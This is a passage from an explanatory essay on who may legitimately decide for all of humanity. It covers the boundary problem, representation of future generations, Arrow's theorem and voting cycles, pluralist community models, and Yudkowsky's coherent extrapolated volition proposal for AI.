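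The last reading is that the process of forming a global people would be too terrible to accept. Peoples have often formed by uniting against a tyrant, so perhaps a global people would need a global tyrant first. Valentini constructs this argument herself from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. She sees no reason why a global people must form that way, since fear of nuclear war might bring states together instead, or existing trade and finance bodies might become democratic one at a time.

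Her replies meet the standard she sets, but that standard is low. She counts an ideal as feasible unless someone has proved it unattainable, and few political ideals would fail that test. She also concedes that the trust and shared principles a global vote requires do not exist yet, which is more useful to someone asking who may decide for humanity this year.

In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Valentini moves further from any general rule, arguing that no single principle, whether of being affected by a decision, being subject to it or belonging together, settles who should have a say. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she had no vote in either the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, yet felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. Britain could easily have included residents like her, and it was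 changing the terms on which they had come, whereas letting the whole world vote for an American president would have been unworkable. On this view, democracy is one of several ways to distribute power, and its justification depends on the values and circumstances in each case. This fits people's intuitions better than the all-affected principle does, but it gives much less guidance about new kinds of decisions, for which there is no existing practice to consult.

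### A people as a group that can act

Much of this argument is about who belongs to the demos. List and Koenig-Archibugi think that theorists have neglected a separate question, whether the group could act once it had formed. They define an agent as something that has beliefs and preferences and acts on its beliefs to satisfy its preferences. They define a demos as a set of people who have a proper claim to membership and could in principle be organised democratically into a state-like agent. It need not have a state already. The population of Europe is closer to meeting this condition than it was a century ago, whereas Yugoslavia's stopped meeting it as the country broke up.

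They suggest two signs that a population has this capacity. One is that it has consistent preferences as a group, which it can lack even when every member's own preferences are consistent (the next section explains how). The other is enough cohesion to carry out what the group decides. People can be cohesive without wanting the same thing. It may be enough that they agree on what they are disagreeing about, for example by placing the options in the same order from left to right, and share some fundamentals such as basic rights.

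Their example is the founding of the International Criminal Court. In the 1990s one group of governments wanted a strong, independent court. Another feared that the great powers would use it against weaker states, and wanted a weak court or none. A third wanted the UN Security Council to control it. At first, each option might have lost to one of the others. In July 1998, after three years of formal talks, 120 governments voted for a fairly strong court, seven voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi give much of the credit to discussion. Campaign groups held workshops with officials, and gave small delegations legal advice and free translations. The conference chair's power to propose a single package also helped.

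This is encouraging evidence about governments but weaker evidence about humanity. List and Koenig-Archibugi had no worldwide data on public opinion about the court, so they treated each government's position as a proxy for its people's, an assumption they call questionable. They also counted each state equally, whatever its population. China, India and the United States, which together have about two-fifths of the world's people, have never joined the court.

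Terry Macdonald, another political theorist, thinks that even this account leaves out half the problem. Macdonald's *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'* compares a democracy to a person. The demos is the mind, which forms a will. Public power, meaning the organisations, skills and resources that get things done, is the body, which determines what the will can achieve. Macdonald doubts that any global electorate would know how to design working government institutions from nothing, though theorists tend to imagine that a people forms first and then builds its institutions. Rousseau had the same doubt about ordinary peoples, so he proposed a lawgiver of almost divine intelligence.

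She proposes that democratic control should develop around power that already exists. States, companies, charities and supply chains form for their own purposes, and people who share an interest in what these bodies do would gradually gain control of them. The result would be many overlapping institutions, each with its own public, instead of a single world electorate.

For messages to the stars, this would mean looking first at who runs the transmitters. A body that licensed powerful transmitters, and answered to more people than the astronomers who use them, would be much easier to create than a world parliament. But it is hard to know which public each institution should answer to. Macdonald says that some collective practices deserve respect and others are dominating or harmful, but in this article she does not work out how to tell them apart. If a transmitter's signal might affect everyone,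 its public would again be all of humanity, and the boundary problem would return.

### People not yet born

People not yet born are the hardest case for all these views. They cannot authorise a representative, object to what one does or dismiss one, and no lottery can draw a sample of them. They cannot trust the living or share a political commitment with them, as Miller and Stilz require of a people. The only remaining way to represent them is to serve their interests, but they cannot say what those are.

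Future people are also difficult to fit into the all-affected principle because present choices affect who will exist, as Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. A large change in energy or transport policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, almost nobody alive would have existed without the change. If it has left the world poorer, these people cannot say that it made them worse off, provided their lives are worth living, because without it they would never have been born.

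This makes the electorate depend on the result of the vote, because no one can list the future people a decision will affect without knowing what the decision is. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any option could affect, but here that would mean including everyone who might ever exist, most of whom never will.

A representative may not need to know who future people will be. Whoever is alive in 2200 will need food, a tolerable climate and protection from disease, and someone can defend those needs today. Parfit himself thought that choosing a worse future could be wrong even if it was worse for nobody in particular. But this reply works only for interests that everyone shares. It does not settle how many people there should be, or how much danger they would accept in return for greater wealth. George Wald dreaded contact with aliens and Philip Morrison looked forward to it,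 and neither could know whether people 50,000 years from now would agree with him.

Thinking of a people as an agent helps a little to explain how future generations can have a say in its decisions. A state can outlast all its current citizens, so those born later inherit its treaties and can withdraw from them. But they only have a say over decisions that can still be reversed, and a radio signal cannot be recalled once it is sent.

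Some governments have appointed officials to speak for the unborn. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they plan for the long term and makes recommendations. A body that doesn't follow a recommendation must publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019. The First Minister cited the motorway's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition contributed.

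An official like the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can question politicians on behalf of future people and make them explain their decisions. This is useful and requires no theory about who those people will be, but it is a weak form of representation. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner, who cannot veto their decisions, and future people cannot complain if the commissioner misjudges what they need. They also cannot stop politicians from closing the office. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

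The United Nations has considered appointing a proxy for the whole world. In 2021 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a special envoy for future generations. The Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, took note of the proposal but did not create the post. At the start of 2025 Guterres had not appointed anyone. His term ends in December 2026, and his successor will be free to take up or drop the idea. An envoy could advise and plead with governments but would have no power to stop them.

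## The view that conflicting values cannot be merged into one will

Even if everyone agreed on who belonged to a global electorate, the electorate would still need a rule for turning its members' views into a decision. Suppose humanity had to choose one of three policies on messages to the stars: ban them, have an international body license them, or leave everyone free to send them. One bloc thinks all messages are dangerous. A second wants people to send some messages, preferably under supervision. A third wants freedom, but prefers a ban to a licensing body, which it fears would let a few governments speak for Earth.

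| Share of humanity | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Ban | Licensing | Freedom |
| 33% | Licensing | Freedom | Ban |
| 32% | Freedom | Ban | Licensing |

When people vote on two policies at a time, the ban beats licensing by 67 to 33, licensing beats freedom by 68 to 32, and freedom beats the ban by 65 to 35. Each bloc ranks the policies consistently, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever policy humanity adopts, about two-thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

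The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They have helped persuade some theorists that humanity may have no common will for anyone to carry out, even if it votes fairly.

### The rule can pick the winner

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If people vote first between the ban and licensing, and then between the winner and freedom, freedom wins. Starting with licensing against freedom leads to a ban, and starting with freedom against the ban leads to licensing. The policy that enters in the second round always wins. Voters can counter this by voting against their real views. In the first sequence, the people who most want a ban could vote for licensing in the opening round, and so avoid freedom, which they like least.

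Even without a cycle, the result can depend on the voting rule. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates. Forty voters rank them A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Under plurality rule, which elects whoever has the most first choices, A wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters all put A last. Mackie says that Margaret Thatcher won in circumstances like these. A run-off would eliminate B, who has the fewest first choices, and C would then beat A by 60 to 40. If voters instead compare the candidates two at a time, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

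The American presidential election of 1912 may have been a real case of this. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* suggests that Theodore Roosevelt might have beaten either of his main rivals in a two-way race, but Woodrow Wilson won the three-way race.

Each of these rules has some merit. Plurality rewards a candidate with many keen supporters, a run-off prevents a win by someone most voters would reject in the final round, and pairwise comparison favours a candidate most people can accept. Humanity would have to choose a rule before it could choose anything else, and it could not choose that rule by voting without already having a rule for the vote.

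### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no cleverer rule would remove the problem. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one by one. Arrow listed conditions that a reasonable method of aggregation (a fixed rule for turning many individual rankings into one collective ranking) should meet, and asked which methods met them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form.

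| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting only among people whose views fit one left-to-right scale |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking | A ranking that a sacred text fixes in advance |
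| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's preferences prevail in every possible case | Copying one person's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count |

The theorem says that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The independence condition rules out methods such as the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in Condorcet's time. The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With four options, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter now moves B to last place, A beats B by 10 points to 9, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The voter may have done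 this on purpose, an objection Borda is said to have answered indignantly by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

A rough version of the proof uses the three blocs again. A group is decisive if the collective ranking must put one option above another whenever all its members do. The group containing everyone is decisive by the Pareto condition. The proof shrinks this group until only one person is left.

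Any decisive group with at least two members can be divided in two. The rule has to accept any rankings, so the first part could have the rankings of the 35 per cent bloc, the second part those of the 33 per cent bloc, and everyone outside the group those of the 32 per cent bloc. Both parts prefer licensing to freedom, and the group is decisive, so the collective ranking must put licensing above freedom. If it also puts the ban above freedom, the first part has got its way against everyone else. If it does not, freedom is at least level with the ban, so licensing must be above the ban, which only the second part wanted. In either case, one of the two parts has prevailed alone.

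A part that prevails alone on one pair of options can also prevail on others. Suppose the first part prevailed alone and got the ban ranked above freedom. By independence, it would do so whatever anyone thought of licensing. Now suppose that everyone prefers freedom to licensing. The collective ranking must then put the ban above freedom and freedom above licensing, and so the ban above licensing, even if everyone outside the first part prefers licensing to the ban. By independence again, opinions about freedom cannot affect how the ban and licensing compare, so the first part prevails on that pair in general. Similar steps extend its power to every pair, which makes it decisive. Repeating the argument on ever smaller groups eventually leaves one person who decides everything.

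Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined rules whose strict preferences are consistent but whose ties need not be. If the other conditions hold, such a rule must let some group decide whenever its members agree, and must give each member a veto. The group could be all of humanity, but then no change would count as an improvement if a single person preferred things as they were. The UN climate talks have a milder form of this problem, because governments decide by consensus and a few can hold up what nearly all the others want.

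### Riker's conclusion

William Riker, an American political scientist, thought these results undermined the idea of a popular will. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he used "populism" for the belief that votes can reveal what the people want, and argued that they cannot. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) distinguishes two arguments in Riker's book. The first is that different fair rules can give different winners from the same preferences, and nobody can test the rules against a correct winner identified independently. The second is that observers see only the votes, and quite different preferences could have produced the same result, because some voters may have voted strategically and somebody chose the agenda.

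Riker still supported elections, because voters can use them to remove bad rulers even if their votes do not combine into one will. This defence does not extend to decisions for humanity, because the world has no ruler to remove. Only Georgia's voters, for example, could have removed the congressman who approved the Arecibo message.

The argument does not favour dictatorship either, because a dictator avoids cycles only by ignoring everyone else's preferences, and the result is just the dictator's own will. People have still used the argument to defend dictatorship. Mackie recalls asking an acquaintance who knew a great deal about China what he thought of its student democracy movement. The man replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

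Riker's conclusion is also too strong for some votes. If nine-tenths of humanity ranked the same option first, that option would win under plurality, a run-off or pairwise comparison, and it would be odd to deny that most people wanted it. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options, because majority rule can then meet every condition. However, somebody has to reduce a long list to those two. The organiser of the 2026 global assembly reported large majorities for its calls, but these do not show whether members would have preferred a rival proposal that nobody put to them.

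### When opinions line up

One reply to Arrow is that people's preferences are usually more orderly than his first condition assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot and Mama wants it cold, and warm is second best for both. Baby wants it warm, then hot, then cold. Warm porridge beats both alternatives by two votes to one. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that, so economists call their preferences single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a shared scale, majority voting never cycles. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other.

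The three policies on messages also seem to form a scale, from a ban through licensing to freedom. The first two blocs' preferences fit it, but the third bloc puts the middle option last. Reordering the scale would not help, because every option is some bloc's last choice and a voter with single-peaked preferences never puts the middle of three options last. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2014) suggests checking all the possible orders as an exercise. If the third bloc came to prefer licensing to a ban, licensing would beat the ban by 65 to 35 and freedom by 68 to 32, without anyone changing their first choice. Christian List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to a single scale in this way.

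At world scale, this reply requires people to agree on what a question is about, even if they disagree on the answer. In the example, two blocs are thinking about safety and the third about power. Climate policy concerns the temperature, who caused the damage, who should pay and whether poor countries may use coal to grow. When a choice has several such dimensions, usually no option beats all the others. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved this in the 1970s. McKelvey also showed that someone who controls the agenda can then lead voters through a series of majority votes to almost any outcome, if they vote honestly.

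Organisers could impose one scale, but this might hide the disagreement instead of resolving it. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, gives the example of a project to train an image generator to depict good public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The system then learned what to produce from majority votes between pairs of images. People tended to prefer the new system's images to the old one's, but neutral answers remained common. These may have meant that the options were well balanced, or that the question did not fit what people cared about. Mushkani argues that participants need the power to challenge the categories as well as to choose within them.

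### Comparing how strongly people care

A second reply is that Arrow's voters don't give enough information. They can say that they prefer a ban to licensing, but not by how much. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. People could instead score each policy from 0 to 10.

| Bloc | Ban | Licensing | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
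| 35% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 32% | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Average for humanity | 4.1 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

These averages always give a ranking, so the cycle disappears and licensing wins. But this result depends on ten points meaning the same to everyone. If members of the third bloc feel three times as strongly as the others, their scores should be 6, 0 and 30. Freedom then wins with an average of 11.3, while licensing stays at 6.5. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved more generally that numerical scores do not avoid Arrow's result unless they can also be compared between people.

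Sen thought that people could often make rough comparisons, such as judging that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, proved that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes.

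Mackie favours the Borda count, partly because it reflects more than which option the majority prefers. He imagines a reception that will serve only one drink to five people from a business school, who like beer best, and four teetotal theologians, who want coffee. Beer wins under majority rule, but on a list of six drinks coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, because the theologians put beer last. Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The theologians rank these below beer, so beer gains points and wins by 61 to 56. Nobody's feelings about beer or coffee have changed, so the Borda count was not measuring how strongly people felt. An organiser who wanted alcohol could have lengthened the list on purpose. Dowding would protect the theologians with a special right instead. He notes that people would sympathise with them even if the business school were full of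 alcoholics who craved beer more than the theologians minded it.

Another possibility is to let people grade the options, for instance as good, acceptable or terrible. A rule that ranks options by their median grade meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow agreed that his framework had left out grading. But this approach works only if the grades mean much the same to everyone. Michael Morreau has shown that if people's standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and something close to Arrow's result holds again. That is a serious problem for an electorate of eight billion people who speak thousands of languages.

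Moral disagreements make comparison even harder. Harsanyi's method might establish that hunger is worse for one person than a tax is for another, but it is less clear what it would mean for one person's belief that animals have rights to be twice as strong as another's belief that they do not. Weighting views by conviction would also give fanatics more influence than doubters and reward exaggeration. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on malice and envy, but somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude.

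### How often cycles happen

Ingham (2013) observes that the main reply to Riker is to challenge his facts. Riker claimed to have found cycles and manipulated agendas in several famous episodes, including Lincoln's election in 1860. Mackie reexamined the historical record and argued that each supposed cycle was absent or unproven. Dowding, who disagrees with Mackie on much of the theory, considers this the finest part of Mackie's book. He adds that critics say Riker's school found only a dozen or so cases of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics.

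Some cycles may have gone unnoticed, because a cycle only appears if people compare every pair of options, which Mackie himself says seldom happens. In theory, cycles should become more common as the number of options grows. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would have no pairwise winner about 9 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 25 per cent with five options and nearly half with ten. Most of Mackie's cases suggest that real opinions are far more orderly than random rankings.

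But Mackie's evidence comes from countries with parties, newspapers and parliaments, which help to organise opinion. Riker's followers also credit institutions with bringing order to otherwise chaotic politics. Humanity as a whole has few such institutions and has never voted on anything. Mackie's evidence therefore gives some reason to expect few cycles, but much less than it would for another national election.

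The rarity of cycles also does not refute Riker's other argument. Mackie's example with 100 voters has no cycle, and the candidates even fit on a single scale from A through B to C, yet three rules elect three different people. Mackie can give good reasons for preferring B, but they are reasons for choosing a rule, and someone could reject them without being mistaken about what the voters want.

### Deciding less together

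If humanity has no single will, perhaps it should make fewer decisions as a single group. Robert Nozick defended this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, and concluded that utopia should be a framework within which people could try many kinds of community.

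Nozick began with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence and decide who lives there. Its inhabitants can leave for worlds they have imagined. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather move to another that would also last. Nobody could keep subjects to exploit, because they would leave. In the real world, the nearest equivalent is a minimal state that protects people from force and lets them join or leave communities as they wish. A community could have strict rules on religion, property or dress, so long as its members had accepted them. Unsuccessful communities would lose members and better ones would replace them, without anyone having to know in advance which would succeed. Nozick admitted that the framework could not satisfy people whose ideal requires everyone else to share it.

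Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, thinks a society needs even less agreement. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each island has its own authority, which lasts as long as its members go along with it. The islands do not need to share an idea of justice, and the state is only an umpire that keeps the peace. For Kukathas the basic freedom is freedom of conscience, which means that nobody should have to live in a way they believe is wrong. People must therefore be free to leave a community, though it does not have to be liberal.

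Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues apply a similar view to artificial intelligence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they say they speak only for themselves. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They say this axiom underlies coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal discussed in the next section. In their view, nobody has to accept the axiom, just as geometers can drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry.

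Leibo and colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. They argue that societies hold together because of courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise, which work even when people disagree about fundamentals. Someone may obey a judge whose ruling they dislike because they accept the court's procedure, fear the police, or obey out of habit. Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

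They propose four principles for AI systems. A system should adapt to the situation it is used in, since a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant may be wrong for technical support. Communities should be able to shape the systems they use. The systems should keep learning as norms change, and users, developers, companies and regulators should share authority over them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar position from economics. He argues that the people who build, use, regulate and live with AI want different things, so institutions have to keep negotiating whose interests count and what to give up for them.

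Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persist despite more education and information. This makes convergence look doubtful but cannot rule it out, because nobody has observed people under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes. Their proposal may hold even if values would eventually converge, because people disagree today and have to live together in the meantime. The greater difficulty is that somebody still has to set limits for everyone, since communities may customise their AI systems only within "broader societal constraints", and the company that supplies the underlying model keeps some basic safety limits.

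### Matters that cannot be divided

A community can choose its own schools, but its climate depends on what every community does. Suppose there are a hundred communities of equal size, and each can spend $1 billion on cutting emissions to prevent $5 billion of damage, spread evenly across the world. A community that acts alone pays $1 billion and gets back $50 million, so it has a strong reason to do nothing. If all of them act, each gains $4 billion after costs. Leibo and colleagues discuss this free-rider problem in connection with reducing the risks of AI. They suggest rewarding contributors and penalising non-contributors, but they do not explain who would have the authority to do so.

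Nozick's principles restrict communities' freedom to pollute, because pollution crosses borders and harms people who never agreed to it. He suggested allowing an activity if its benefits were large enough to compensate everyone it harmed. Applying this to the climate means putting a price on a drowned island or a failed harvest. The people concerned disagree about those prices, so setting them would again require combining their values.

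Others think separate decisions can achieve more than this suggests. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Leibo and colleagues draw on, argued that cities, regions and countries need not wait for a single world authority before acting on the climate. The Paris Agreement of 2015 partly works this way, since each country sets its own target. Almost every country joined, but the UN Environment Programme has repeatedly found that the targets fall short of the agreement's goals. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, did better. It set common limits and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Governments could agree to it without sharing a philosophy, which supports Leibo and colleagues, but they still had to make one decision together.

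Letting each community decide whether to send messages to the stars would amount to choosing freedom, one of the three policies that humanity disagreed about. Because a single sender commits everybody, the outcome depends on the least careful judgement, even if each community is careful. Suppose sending is a bad idea, and each of a hundred communities has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them sends a message is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

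Communities may also care about what happens inside other communities, even when nothing physical crosses the border. Sen showed in 1970 that respecting everyone's private choices can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. For example, a devout town might think a book corrupts children, while a secular town thinks it improves them. The devout town would most like neither town's schools to teach the book. Failing that, it would rather teach the book to its own sceptical children than let the secular town's children read it. The secular town's first choice is for the devout children to read the book, its second is to teach the book itself, and its last is for nobody to read it. If each town decides for itself, only the secular town teaches the book, yet both would prefer that only the devout town taught it. They could strike a bargain, an example of the moral trade discussed in a later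 section, but they would give up some of the independence that the archipelago was meant to protect.

### People who cannot leave

Separate communities protect their members only if members can leave, and leaving can be very costly. The Hutterites are a Christian group who own their property in common. After a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, the men asked for a share of the colony's assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that they were entitled to nothing, so they could follow their consciences only by giving up the property they had worked for.

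Children have even less choice. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age fourteen. Justice Douglas objected in part because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. Nozick saw the problem and thought somebody must make sure children learn about other ways of life. He did not work out how, and a community might regard those lessons as an attack on its own way of life.

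The political theorist Susan Okin pressed this objection on behalf of women. Girls in many traditional communities get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn early that a good woman does not leave. So the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A woman may also want better treatment within her family or religion but be unwilling to abandon them. The right to leave lets her choose between obeying the rules and losing her community, while a vote or a court might help her change the rules.

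Kukathas accepts that some communities in his archipelago would treat their members badly. He does not think someone is unfree just because she has never considered living differently. His main argument is that the alternative is worse, because a state strong enough to correct every community can impose its own errors on all of them. Australian governments, for example, took many Aboriginal children from their families, often claiming that it was for the children's good. But the danger of a powerful state does not show that communities should have almost unlimited power over children. Laws that ban forced marriage or guarantee basic schooling give a state much less power than the right to remove children at will.

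Leibo and colleagues allow more intervention than Kukathas does. They say their view does not mean "anything goes", and they accept widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes. One of their examples of order through coercion is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after 1954, which overrode the values of many white Southern communities. They also note that a society can function while many people only act as if they agree with its rules. The same is true inside a community, so peace between communities does not prove that their members want to live in them.

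A person who is free to leave one country still needs another to let them in. The United Nations estimates that about 304 million people, less than 4 per cent of humanity, lived outside the country of their birth in 2024. Many others would no doubt have stayed anyway, but refugees often find that no country will accept them. For the right to leave to mean much, some communities would have to take in people they had not chosen and agree on how many each should take.

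## The view that a few may act for all by following what everyone would endorse

Even a world of separate communities needs some common limits, and somebody has to set them before people have agreed who should. New governments face the same difficulty. *All Foundings Are Forced* (Applbaum, 2012) describes how a self-appointed council in Benghazi declared itself the only legitimate representative of the Libyan people in March 2011, although it did not control most of the country. The American revolutionaries of 1776 had no proper way to choose a procedure for declaring independence. By Applbaum's count, only two of the 193 members of the United Nations were independent before 1797 and have since avoided a break in government through revolution, coup or occupation.

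If a few people usually have to act first, without permission, perhaps what matters is how they act. Some writers think these few may act for humanity if they do what everyone would endorse after learning more and thinking longer.

### The case for acting on what everyone would want

Suppose a small group has the power to settle something for everyone, and did not ask for it. If the group does nothing, it leaves the matter to chance or to whoever gets the power next. If it follows its own values, it rules over everybody else. It could hold a world vote, but it would have to choose the electorate and the voting rule, and the result might bind later generations to what people happen to believe this year. Or it could try to work out what people would want if they understood the choice, and do that wherever they would agree. Doctors do something similar when they treat an unconscious patient.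 Although the group would still choose the method, it would not pick the outcome to suit itself.

This view is most developed in writing about artificial intelligence, because some people expect the first developers of a machine far more intelligent than humans to have the power to act for everyone. Yudkowsky (2004) defends it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine and are afraid of ruining the future by mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would ignore them. They might persuade him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the calculation. But then they have reason to follow the same advice, and so does Yudkowsky, himself an atheist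 of Jewish background.

The argument can persuade only people who already suspect that they could be badly wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, since he has to imagine exceptionally cautious terrorists. Someone who is certain of a revelation has no reason to take the advice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky calls his proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In it, a powerful AI would model each living person's mind and predict what that person would want under better conditions. He describes these conditions in four phrases and explains two of them using the example of a man called Fred.

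| Condition | What the AI would do | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Correct mistaken beliefs | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
| Thought faster | Allow for more time and intelligence | You plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but a week's thought would reveal a simpler way |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Reduce motives that the person rejects | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
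| Had grown up farther together | Predict how people would influence one another | Nobody makes all their decisions alone in a padded cell |

These predictions can go wrong in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that the prediction is uncertain, for instance because Fred's later views depend on chance. Muddle means that his wishes contradict one another, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would accept at once that he wants box B, but he might need years of education to agree with some other extrapolated wishes, and a few might never make sense to him.

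Yudkowsky wanted any government by these predictions to be temporary. The AI's first task would be to find out what arrangement people would choose, which might be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He hoped people would vote directly once their decisions were close enough to what they would want on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that CEV is much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI.

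### What happens where wishes conflict

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A majority is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it extrapolated us so far that it predicted we would probably love cheesecake for reasons we cannot now understand. That prediction would be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

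Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from a machine that turned them into paperclips, but they would not all want the same pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine without choosing the toppings. Yudkowsky thought the AI should shut down safely if people agreed on nothing at all. He accepted that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense, and said nobody should force an answer by computing something else.

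This avoids some of the trouble that Arrow's theorem causes, because the AI does not have to rank every option. But comparing a strong wish with a weak one still requires a common scale for different people's feelings, and Yudkowsky does not supply one. Leaving options open is also not always neutral. The three blocs wanted to ban messages to the stars, license them or leave everyone free to send them. Nobody can recall a message, so keeping the options open means sending nothing for now. This gives the bloc that wants a ban its way, even though 33 per cent put a ban last.

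More knowledge might settle the dispute between Ryle and Drake, which was partly about whether aliens could harm us. It is less clear that it would settle the one between Wald, who dreaded learning from a superior civilisation, and Morrison, who looked forward to it. Yudkowsky thought that many conflicts would fade, because they rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, as with Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis, while the benevolent wishes of people who love everybody add up. But hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual, and if most people hate the same small minority, their hatred adds up too.

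Yudkowsky saw this danger. He called it "a real possibility" that perhaps 80 per cent of people would still be selfish after all that reflection, and would vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he thought the programmers would then be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three of them wrong. He would allow at most a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and can answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI discards the result if the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors are against it. The AI then tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes are against that result too,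 it shuts down.

A veto gives the few much less power than a free choice would, but still more than anyone else has. Yudkowsky answers that people may always refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. That is persuasive when refusing leaves the world as it was, but less so if the project was the only protection against some disaster, because then whoever can switch it off can threaten everyone.

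### Putting off the large decisions

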